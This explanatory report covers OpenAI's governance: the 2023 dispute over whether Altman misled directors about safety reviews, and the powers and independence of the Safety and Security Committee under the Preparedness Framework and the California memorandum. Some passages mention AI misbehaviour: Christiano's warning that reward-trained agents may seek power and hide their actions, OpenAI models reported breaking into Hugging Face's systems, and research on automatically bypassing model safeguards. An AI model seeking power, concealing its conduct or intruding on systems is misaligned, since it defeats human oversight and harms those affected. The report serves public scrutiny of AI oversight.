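Those who think that Altman misled the board can point out that all three errors favoured a launch. Review of the three features looked more complete than it was, and review of GPT-4 Turbo looked less necessary than it was. Because the directors heard nothing about India, they went on thinking safety review more reliable than it was. Honest confusion should sometimes produce the opposite mistake, such as telling directors that a feature was still waiting for approval when it already had it. Nobody has reported such a mistake, though nobody would have had much reason to complain about one.

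The accusers also held different positions. Toner was an outside director and Murati ran much of the company. Murati now heads a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has a competing interest. Sutskever also left to start a company, but when he testified he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, neither of which gave him a reason to damage its chief executive.

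Toner accepts that Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any single case, but argues that after years of such cases the directors could no longer believe the explanations. This reasoning is sound if the cases are independent and nobody has selected them to make a point. Both conditions are doubtful here. Much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so the two are not separate witnesses to most of its contents. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", a phrase that Toner and McCauley had already attributed to senior managers in 2024.

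Sutskever had also wanted Altman gone for some time. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence. In his deposition, he said more narrowly that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and that directors asked him for screenshots after they had discussed the subject. He agreed that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In either account, he had probably made up his mind before he put the memo together.

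The review process itself could have caused confusion. The Deployment Safety Board was new and involved two companies, and according to Microsoft it had replaced an earlier body by some point in 2023. The disputed items were also borderline, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a faster version of a model that had already passed needed another review, or whether one company's limited test counted as a release.

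OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to probe GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, a chemical engineering professor, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent. Most of the outside testers interviewed by Sherwood News thought that OpenAI took safety seriously and that its process was robust. This evidence makes it less likely that managers set out to avoid scrutiny, but good testing doesn't guarantee that directors get an accurate account of the results.

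By late 2023, the two sides on the board had enough reason to suspect each other that people could see mistakes as lies. Hagey described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" in an interview for TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. In October, Toner published a paper that praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave. Toner says Altman lied to other directors to get her removed.

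Altman has not given a detailed public answer on the three episodes. When Molo asked him in court whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there were "some times in my life when I did not", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost any honest person would have to say the same, so the answer helps neither side much.

Confusion seems a fair explanation for GPT-4 Turbo and a possible one for India, but it explains the three features less well. Directors probably received at least one materially wrong account of a safety review. Altman may have known it was wrong, but that is much less certain, and the public evidence is too limited to settle it.

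### Documents that could settle the matter

The dispute has relied heavily on people's memories, but most of the disputed facts should be in writing, and a few documents would do much to help resolve it.

| What is in dispute | What to compare | Would suggest deception | Would suggest confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three GPT-4 features | The reviewers' dated decisions and the minutes of the directors' meeting | Altman already knew that two lacked approval | The decisions were conditional, or reached him later |
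| The test in India | Microsoft's messages to OpenAI and the papers for later board meetings | Altman knew of the test and left it out of his reports | He learned late, or Microsoft denied it to him too |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The Deployment Safety Board's rules and Altman's messages with Kwon | Kwon had told him plainly that the model needed a review | Kwon's advice was ambiguous |

The question about the features would be the easiest to settle, since two dated documents might be enough. The one about GPT-4 Turbo would be the hardest, because OpenAI could claim that Kwon's messages were confidential legal advice. WilmerHale may well have seen most of this material among the documents it collected, so publishing its full report would be the quickest way to find out.

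OpenAI changed how directors receive safety information soon after Altman's return. In December 2023 it announced that a new staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, would review safety reports and send them to managers and the board at the same time, according to ETV Bharat. Managers would still decide, but the board could reverse their decisions. Such a rule would have let directors read the findings on the three GPT-4 features themselves instead of relying on Altman's account. It would help less with a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo. If managers conclude that a model needs no review, there may be no report to send, and directors would have no way of knowing that one was missing.

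## How the committee was formed and how independent it is

Under the arrangement of December 2023, safety reports went to OpenAI's whole board. On 28 May 2024 the board formed the Safety and Security Committee, a smaller group with particular responsibility for safety. At first the committee included Altman and five of his staff, who could hardly act as an outside check on management. They left in September 2024, but the committee's independence is still in question because most of its members are also directors of the company they oversee, at least one runs a business that buys from OpenAI, and nearly all the committee's information comes from managers.

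### The departures of May 2024 and the first members

Two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month. According to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Leike publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. A few days before the committee was formed, news also emerged that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, an internal AI safety group, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) reported.

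A committee of directors reviews what managers do and does not carry out safety research, so forming one did not replace the researchers OpenAI had lost. Some press accounts misleadingly treated the committee as the team's replacement. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead "a new team with the same charge", but OpenAI's announcement named Bret Taylor as chair and listed Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as the other directors.

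OpenAI did not mention the departures in its announcement. It said it had recently begun training its next frontier (most advanced) model, which it expected to reach a new level of capability. That was a sensible time to form such a committee, but the company also had an obvious reason to answer Leike's criticism quickly.

Five employees joined the four directors: Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness; Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems; John Schulman, the head of alignment science; Matt Knight, the head of security; and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. OpenAI wrote that they would "also be on the committee", but did not say whether they could vote. It also promised to consult outside experts, and named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising the company on security.

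The committee gained two more outside directors over the summer. Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined in June when he was appointed to the board. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed on 8 August. He was the committee's first outside director to specialise in AI safety. In 2023 his research team had shown how to bypass language models' safeguards automatically, according to OpenAI (2024).

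### The 90-day review

The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes and developing them further. It would then make recommendations to the full board, which would decide what to adopt. On 16 September, about three weeks after the 90 days ended, the company published the result in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The recommendations covered five areas:

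- Governance. The committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with a say over launches that included authority to delay them.
- Security. OpenAI would divide up internal access to information more strictly, hire more people for round-the-clock security work and consider a body through which AI companies could share intelligence about threats.
- Transparency. It would look for more ways to explain its safety work, beyond the system cards it already published on the capabilities and risks of its models.
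- Outside collaboration. It would seek more independent testing of its models and work with government bodies, including Los Alamos National Laboratory and the American and British AI safety institutes.
- A single safety framework. OpenAI would bring its launch procedures together under clearly defined criteria for success, which the committee would approve.

Outsiders could readily check only the changes promised in the recommendations on governance and the single framework. In much of the rest, OpenAI committed to "explore" or "look for" things, or described work it had already begun. The company published only its own summary of the recommendations. It had said in May that it would report on "adopted recommendations", so the summary would not have included any proposal that the full board rejected.

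The review was also awkward because Weng and Knight were helping to evaluate safety and security processes that they ran themselves, and Altman, their chief executive, sat on the same committee. Weng and Knight presumably knew the weaknesses better than anybody, so the outside directors would have needed to hear from them, but they could have given evidence without being members. An employee who thought Altman was rushing launches would also have found it easier to tell a committee that didn't include him.

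### The change of September 2024

When OpenAI adopted the governance recommendation, Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed as members. The board set out the new committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September, the day before the announcement. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to publish the consent.

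OpenAI's update listed the new members but did not mention that Altman had left. Morris wrote that the change was "seemingly" meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest. That is the natural reading, though OpenAI did not confirm it. Taylor's exit attracted less attention, even though he had chaired the committee. He still chairs the full board and runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, so his departure removed a commercial tie from the committee.

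### Four kinds of independence

OpenAI has described the committee as independent since that change. The word can refer to at least four things.

The committee is independent of management if no member is an executive or employee and managers cannot choose or remove members. It is independent of the Group's board if its members do not also serve as directors of the company whose releases they review. It is financially independent if neither its members nor their own businesses stand to gain or lose much from what OpenAI releases and when. It has independent access to expertise and evidence if it can get the facts about a model, and have them assessed, without relying entirely on the people it oversees.

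A committee can have some of these and lack others. For example, a retired professor with no shares, clients or seat on the company's board would still be a weak overseer if he read only the summaries managers chose to send him.

The table follows the committee's membership through each change.

| Date | Members | Executives and employees | Directors of the Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman and five employees | 6 of 9 | The Group did not yet exist |
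| June 2024 | Nakasone joins | 6 of 10 | The Group did not yet exist |
| 8 August 2024 | Kolter joins | 6 of 11, if all five employees were still members | The Group did not yet exist |
| 16 September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | None of 4 | The Group did not yet exist |
| 28 October 2025 | Same members, after the restructuring | None of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | None of 5 | 3 of 5 |

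In October 2026 the members are therefore Kolter as chair, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and, very probably, Seligman. Her membership is slightly uncertain because Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (June 2026) mentions committee seats for Kolter, D'Angelo and Nakasone but not for her. Its short profile of her is mostly about her legal career, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced her departure, so the omission probably does not mean that she has left.

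### Independence from management

Employees and executives made up two-thirds of the first committee. They kept a smaller majority after Nakasone and Kolter joined, so if the employees had votes, Altman and his staff could have outvoted all the outside directors combined. The harm was limited at the time because the committee could only advise the full board, where outside directors were in the majority. The same membership would have been much harder to defend once the committee could delay a launch, but OpenAI changed the membership on the same day it gave the committee that power.

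Since then no member has worked for the company. Christiano left it in 2021, and five years is a long time in this field.

Managers still have some say in who belongs to the committee, because it is a committee of the Foundation's board and Altman is one of that board's eleven directors. He cannot choose its members alone, but the board replaced most of the committee less than four months after creating it and could presumably do so again. The public rules protect only the position of chair. The California memorandum, which OpenAI signed in October 2025 as part of the restructuring, would not prevent the board from putting Altman back on the committee as an ordinary member, though the unpublished written consent may.

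### The rules on shared directors

Overlap with the company's board first became an issue in October 2025, when the restructuring gave the business its own board. Taylor, Altman and most of the other directors took seats on both boards, and three of the committee's four members became directors of the company they were overseeing. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) limits the overlap in two paragraphs.

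Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the Group. The paragraph names Kolter as the chair when the restructuring took effect, but does not require the Foundation to keep him. It also gives Kolter the right to attend meetings of the Group's board and that board's committees, and to receive the board's papers. The chair can therefore hear the Group's directors discuss a launch, and speak to them about it if they let him, but he has no vote.

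Paragraph 14 of the memorandum required at least one current Foundation director besides the chair to be serving only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. This director did not have to join the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone who worked only on the Foundation's grants, and three of the committee's four members could have remained on both boards.

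Larry Summers, who was not on the committee, left OpenAI's board in November 2025 (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*), which left seven directors sitting on both boards. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both, bringing the number to nine. When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in early September, Kolter was the only director who sat on just the Foundation's board.

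Christiano joined on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, says his appointment met the requirement but calls this the "bare minimum". It suggests that the timing had more to do with publicity after a summer of safety incidents.

The word "current" can be read in two ways. If it means in office when OpenAI signed the memorandum, Christiano does not count, because he was not a director then. OpenAI also seemed to expect a sitting director to give up a seat at the Group, since it wrote on its page about the company's structure that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only at the Foundation. But if "current" means in office when the deadline arrives, Christiano plainly qualifies.

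The second reading seems more natural for a rule about who should be on the board a year later, and OpenAI very probably met the deadline. But appointing a newcomer left the number of shared directors at nine, whereas it would have fallen to eight if a sitting director had left the Group's board.

### Christiano's appointment and recusals

Christiano is among the best-known researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When he joined the board, he was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models.

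Christiano (2026) gave his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that rapid progress in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

His argument has two steps. First, he thought AI systems might be able to do all the work of AI research within anything from several months to several years. Better systems would then produce still better ones, and six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade. Second, companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was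 more than theoretical.

Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", and he hoped to bring expertise to the committee. He wanted companies to slow development where necessary and to share evidence about their safeguards. He wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. Raj's headline, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, makes his position sound like an attack on OpenAI alone.

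It is unusual for a new director to publish such a warning on his first day, and it suggests that he is willing to disagree with management in public. That is useful evidence that he thinks independently. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the risks. But he has at most one vote of five, so the others can outvote him even if he speaks openly.

Paragraph 14 did not require OpenAI to make Christiano a non-voting observer at the Group, though OpenAI had promised this on its web page about its structure. The memorandum guarantees safety papers to Kolter, the committee's chair, but not to Christiano, the second director. If the Group sent Christiano less than it sent Kolter, he would have no clear ground for complaint under the memorandum.

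In a footnote to its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation said that, as a "Senior Technical Advisor", Christiano would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. These recusals apply only to his government job. They keep him from advising the government on a company he helps to direct and from testing its competitors' models, but he can still take part in the committee's decisions.

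They do leave a gap on OpenAI's side. The committee might have to consider test results from the government body that employs Christiano, or decide how to respond to its advice, and the footnote does not cover those cases. They are less worrying than the ones it does cover, since a government adviser has little to gain from an early launch, but a published rule would still help.

### Whether shared directors weaken the committee

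Not For Private Gain regards the near-total overlap of the two boards as one of the main obstacles to independent oversight, though it had called the final terms of the restructuring "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the overlap as a built-in conflict of interest because directors must put the mission first at the Foundation while helping to raise the value of the Group for its investors.

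The law reduces this conflict in principle. On safety and security matters, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so a director on both boards should apply the same test at each. Directors who serve on both must also take annual training on their duties. The Group's own chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, so it is hardly independent.

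Committee members who also sit on the Group's board can still feel pressure from its earlier decisions, whatever their legal duties. Suppose that in March the board approves a budget that depends on a new model going on sale in September. In August, the committee receives troubling test results and must decide whether to ask for a delay. Three of its five members voted for the budget, know what a delay will cost and will have to explain the shortfall to their colleagues. They may still make the right decision, but the other two, Kolter and Christiano, can assess the results without having approved the budget.

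OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to make the mission and commercial success "advance together" and to avoid fragmented governance. There is a reasonable case for this. Directors on the company's board learn about its plans early and take part in decisions that shape safety long before a launch, such as how much to spend on it and whether to keep the chief executive. A committee of only outsiders might hear about problems late and have nobody to argue for its view when the Group's directors vote.

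This defence is weaker on knowledge than on influence. Kolter can attend the same meetings and read the same papers without being a director, so observer seats could give every committee member the information without the divided loyalty. An observer cannot vote on a budget, however, so directors do have more influence. Even so, the committee hardly needs three members with votes at the Group, since one or two would give it enough influence there.

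The committee now has a chair from outside the Group's board and three members from within it, which is better than the mix before Christiano arrived. But if it decides by majority vote, the two members who serve only the Foundation cannot carry a decision alone. OpenAI could change that by having one of the other three, D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, give up their seat on the Group's board and become an observer, as its page on the company's structure seemed to promise. Three of the committee's five members would then serve only the Foundation.

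### Members' outside interests

Most members of the first committee had financial ties to OpenAI. Six of the nine, including Altman, worked for the company. Altman held no OpenAI shares, according to Inside Philanthropy, but he had invested in businesses that supply it or work with it, including the energy company Helion. Taylor's and D'Angelo's companies were OpenAI customers. The September 2024 change removed all of these ties from the committee except D'Angelo's.

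D'Angelo is chief executive of Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major customer of OpenAI, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. Poe's users presumably want the newest models, so an early launch could help his business, though a model that misbehaved could hurt it. The campaign counted six of the ten directors the Foundation had before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo was the only one of the six on the committee.

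The campaign's list does not include Kolter, although he has had business interests close to the committee's work. According to OpenAI, when he joined the board in 2024 he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. It is not clear whether he still holds either position. Gray Swan is more relevant because such a company can profit when AI developers pay for more testing or better safeguards.

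That interest would usually bias Kolter towards caution about a release, which is less worrying in a safety committee than a bias towards releasing. It would become a real problem if Gray Swan depended on OpenAI for business, because Kolter would then have a reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI's managers. It would also be a problem if the committee had to decide whether OpenAI should buy the kind of service Gray Swan sells. OpenAI could deal with most of this by publishing any payments between the two companies and keeping Kolter out of decisions about suppliers.

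The other members' known interests are more distant. Seligman was a director of Intuitive Machines, a space exploration company, in May 2024, according to Verdict. Nakasone has founded an institute for national security at Vanderbilt University. Christiano, a former employee, may have received shares in OpenAI, since current and former staff hold part of the Group. Neither the Foundation's announcement nor his own statement says whether he has any. If he does, their value could be large enough to matter, and the Foundation should disclose it.

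OpenAI has promised rules on conflicts of interest but has published few of them. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must have "robust" conflict of interest policies, and a majority of the Group's directors must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board itself decides which directors meet this requirement. The requirement does not apply to Kolter or Christiano, who are not Group directors, and the Safety and Security Committee has no equivalent. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy.

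Directors with a conflict of interest usually recuse themselves, which is practical when the conflict concerns a single contract. But D'Angelo would miss nearly all of the committee's important work if he left whenever it discussed a model that Poe might offer. The Foundation can therefore either accept his conflict and disclose it properly, or choose another member. Accepting it seems tolerable, since he is now one of five members and his interest is public. It would be harder to justify if several committee members were customers, as three other directors on the Foundation's board are.

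### Expertise and access to evidence

When the committee changed in September 2024, it lost the five members who knew the most about OpenAI's models. In their place, OpenAI promised briefings from company leaders on safety evaluations, regular reports on current and future models, and regular contact with its safety and security teams. The new arrangements did not include the outside advisers of May 2024, though the company may have continued to consult them.

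The remaining members were better able to question technical staff than the outside directors had been in May. Taylor and D'Angelo had run software companies and Seligman was a lawyer, whereas Kolter had spent years studying how AI safeguards fail and Nakasone knew about attacks on computer networks. Christiano had also done alignment research and evaluated models for the government. By October 2026 the committee had as much relevant expertise as one could reasonably expect from five part-time directors.

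The briefings and reports that OpenAI promised all come from the company. Kolter can recognise a weak test when he reads about it, but he cannot easily discover that a test was never run or that a result was not passed on. Contact with OpenAI's safety teams helps because directors can hear from the people who did the work as well as from their managers, but those people depend on the same managers for their jobs.

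The obvious way to make the committee more independent would be to give it its own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anybody to help it oversee the company. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. In June, Inside Philanthropy listed the appointments of a finance chief, a director of operations and the heads of grant programmes, and the Foundation was still looking for an executive director. At the same trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer is consistent with the Foundation's hiring, but he had been asked about safety research and may not have meant to exclude oversight from the nonprofit's role.

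The Foundation may have assigned people to this work without announcing it. If it has not, the Group's managers are not clearly to blame, because paragraph 13 of the California memorandum requires the Group to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. Borrowed employees' careers would still depend on the Group, so the committee would do better to hire a few evaluators itself. The Foundation could easily afford them, since in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The evaluators would need access to models before release in order to test them, and paragraph 13 already lists AI models among the resources that the Foundation may request.

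## What the committee may delay, halt or require

Since May 2024, OpenAI, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee and California's attorney general have given conflicting accounts of whether the committee can stop a model's release by itself or can only ask someone else to stop it. The public cannot check these accounts against the original documents, because OpenAI has not published the board's written consent of September 2024 or the contract that applies the committee's authority to the Group.

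### The wordings compared

OpenAI described the committee's role in announcements in May and September 2024, and again in February 2025 in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, also describes the role, along with how the company measures dangerous capabilities and which safeguards each level requires. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes it in paragraphs 9 and 11. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes the description Kolter gave the Associated Press.

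| Date and document | What the committee can do | Who has the last word, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, OpenAI's first announcement | Make recommendations | The full board |
| September 2024, OpenAI's update | Delay a release, "along with the full board" | Either the committee or the two bodies together |
| February 2025, OpenAI's summit paper | Delay a release | The committee |
| April 2025, Preparedness Framework | Review managers' decisions and require reports | The full board |
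| October 2025, paragraph 9 | Use "an effective approval right" | The committee |
| October 2025, paragraph 11 | Require mitigations, up to halting a release | The committee |
| November 2025, Kolter's interview | "Request delays" | Whoever receives the request |

The September 2024 wording is ambiguous about whether the committee and the full board share one power to delay a release or each hold it separately. If they share it, the committee is still an adviser, as it was in May, because it cannot delay a release until the board agrees. The February paper supports the reading that the powers are separate, because it mentions only the committee. The Preparedness Framework supports the reading that the power is shared, because it lets the committee "review decisions" but allows only the board to reverse them. The difference mattered in practice because Altman had left the committee but still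 sat on the board.

A delay is also meant to be temporary. Under the September wording, it lasts until safety concerns "are addressed", but OpenAI did not explain who decides when they have been. If managers decide, they could answer a concern with a memo and release the model the next day. If the committee decides and nobody can fix the problem, the delay could last indefinitely, which would amount to a ban.

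The strongest wording is in paragraph 9 of the memorandum, which requires the Group and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee an effective approval right over the Group's actions relating to safety and security. Taken literally, this would mean that the Group cannot take such an action until the committee has agreed. The paragraph also preserves the authorities in the board's consent of September 2024, but the one example it gives is "overseeing and reviewing" OpenAI's safety and security processes and practices for developing and deploying models, which describes supervision.

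The word "effective" probably means "in effect", which weakens the right somewhat, because the committee may have something like an approval right without a formal vote on each model. The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not described that practice. The contract preserves a real right of approval if managers in 2025 waited for the committee's agreement before every important launch, but only a chance to object if they briefed the committee and went ahead unless it objected.

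The scope of the right is also unclear. Nearly everything an AI developer does bears on safety or security, including who guards the data centres, and five part-time directors cannot approve all of it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase "safety and security". The campaign also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The committee would have a say over such a contract if the phrase covers who uses a model and for what purpose, but perhaps not if it covers only testing and safeguards.

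Paragraph 11 is narrower and clearer. Without the full board's agreement, the committee may require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The milder measures may be more useful than a halt, because directors who are reluctant to cancel a launch might still insist on a minimum age, another month of testing or a smaller first group of users.

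Paragraph 11 lets the committee stop a launch, but it does not require managers to wait for the committee's approval.

The full board also keeps some control over how long the power lasts, because it can change the committee's authority if the nonprofit gives the attorney general advance notice of any material change. The nonprofit does not need his consent, and paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period. Paragraph 19, by contrast, requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters out of California.

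Kolter's wording is the weakest of the seven, because making a request requires no special authority. He told the Associated Press that the committee can "do things like request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He was probably just being polite. He gave this as an example, and he said in the same interview that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed the committee's existing authorities. A request also has more force when the person making it can follow it with an order. But he used the verb again at the Musk trial in 2026, when he said the committee had "formally requested" delays, so managers may receive these decisions as requests.

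The committee can very probably require a delay by itself. OpenAI signed the memorandum after publishing the September 2024 and April 2025 wordings, and paragraph 11 of the memorandum describes the power as one the committee already "has". It is much less certain that a launch needs the committee's agreement. Kolter also referred in his testimony to a "final review" of models, which suggests a routine step before a launch but doesn't show whether managers must wait for its result.

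### How a model reaches the committee

The Preparedness Framework contains OpenAI's only detailed public account of who decides on a release. Under version 2, published in April 2025, a new frontier model goes through four steps.

1. Capability tests. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They are looking for two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give people with only basic technical training enough help to create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Attackers may find ways around a model's refusals, so staff test a version that hardly ever refuses. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.

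2. The Safety Advisory Group's advice. This internal group of OpenAI leaders reads the report and judges whether the model has reached either level. It may ask for deeper research first, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. If the model has reached High, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could come about, how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or different conditions for the release.

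3. Management's decision. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision to release or not, and accepts whatever risk remains. Management also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, for terms of one year, and its chair. It can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its advice.

4. The committee's review. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes". The committee can review management's decisions and require reports and information. The board may then reverse a decision or order a different course.

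The fourth step has no timetable. The committee "can" review a decision, but OpenAI does not promise that it will do so before the launch, or that managers will leave enough time for a review. The board could reverse a decision weeks after the public started using the model. Managers may well brief the committee earlier, as OpenAI promised in September 2024 for major releases, but the framework does not require them to.

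The fourth step is also out of date. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework does not describe the Group, which did not exist when OpenAI wrote the framework, or the committee's power under paragraph 11. The memorandum should prevail where it differs from the framework, because it is a later agreement with a state official and the framework is the company's own policy. The committee can therefore order changes itself instead of asking the board to reverse management's decision.

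There is some doubt about who now carries out the first step. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insisted that the team still existed. Even if the newspaper is right, other staff may have taken over the tests. The committee would want to know which managers those staff now report to, because a team that answers to the people launching a product has more reason to pass it.

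### Versions of the framework since 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. The preparedness team was to do the technical work and send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. That month, OpenAI also promised to send the group's reports to managers and the board simultaneously, but Version 2 does not repeat this promise. The group's recommendations go to management, and the committee has to rely on the "visibility" that OpenAI gives it or ask for more. If OpenAI stopped sending the reports to directors and managers at the same time, it became easier for managers to decide first and explain afterwards.

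Version 2 also narrowed the framework. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said played no part in how it used the framework, and stopped tracking persuasion, which it now handles through other policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. A narrower framework is easier to apply, but it gives the committee less routine evidence about the risks it leaves out.

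OpenAI promised in September 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework, but version 2 does not mention this approval either. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and management decides on them, so on paper managers write the rules the committee uses to judge their launches. In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff to present material updates to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. OpenAI may have meant a different framework in 2024, or the committee may have approved version 2 without OpenAI announcing it.

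OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 the framework had gone 17 months without an update, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had by then begun a revision, which it announced in August after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a new model called Astra had shown signs of dangerous cyber abilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that when OpenAI published training guidelines at the end of September, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from research to public release. It does not appear to have issued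 a third version of the framework by that date, so version 2 is very probably still in force.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. Version 2 has no list of safeguards for that level, because OpenAI expected to add one before any model reached it. The committee therefore had no published standard to compare managers' proposed safeguards against, and had to rely more on its own judgment.

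### A hypothetical model that passes every test

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a new voice model that is patient, affectionate and available all night. Its capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research are well below High, but the committee's members worry that lonely users will come to depend on it and that people in a mental health crisis will talk to it instead of getting help.

At the first step, nobody has to test for emotional dependence. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it could cause "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence develops slowly and is hard to measure, so it would probably fail at least two of these conditions, even if it eventually harmed many people.

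The companion framework of May 2026 does not help much. OpenAI set a far lower threshold in it, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident. The framework also covers "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI uses that term for things like influence operations and election interference, not for a user growing too attached to a chatbot.

The Safety Advisory Group would therefore receive a Capabilities Report with nothing alarming in it, and could recommend taking no further action. No one would have to write a Safeguards Report. The chief executive could then approve the launch without breaking any rule in the framework.

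He might still have thought about mental health. CIOL's *OpenAI Seeks Head of Preparedness as AI Risks Move Center Stage* (2025) reproduces a post in which Altman named it among the challenges facing the company's future head of preparedness. OpenAI also says it studies its models' effects on emotional well-being outside the framework. So evidence might exist, but no one in the decision chain is required to give it to the committee.

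The committee clearly has the authority to act at the fourth step. Kolter told the Associated Press that the effects of AI on people's mental health need attention "from a safety standpoint", and that the committee's concerns go beyond catastrophes. Paragraph 11 was written for models like this one, which pass the thresholds but still worry the directors. The directors may not weigh lost sales against the harm, because they must decide such matters on the mission alone.

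To use its authority before Thursday, the committee would first have to ask managers what they know about long conversations and users in distress. Then presumably at least three of its five members would have to agree on a measure, although OpenAI has not published the voting rules. They might require the model to direct users in crisis to human help, or postpone the launch for an eight-week trial. Finally, they would have to tell the Group's managers, who must carry out the decision.

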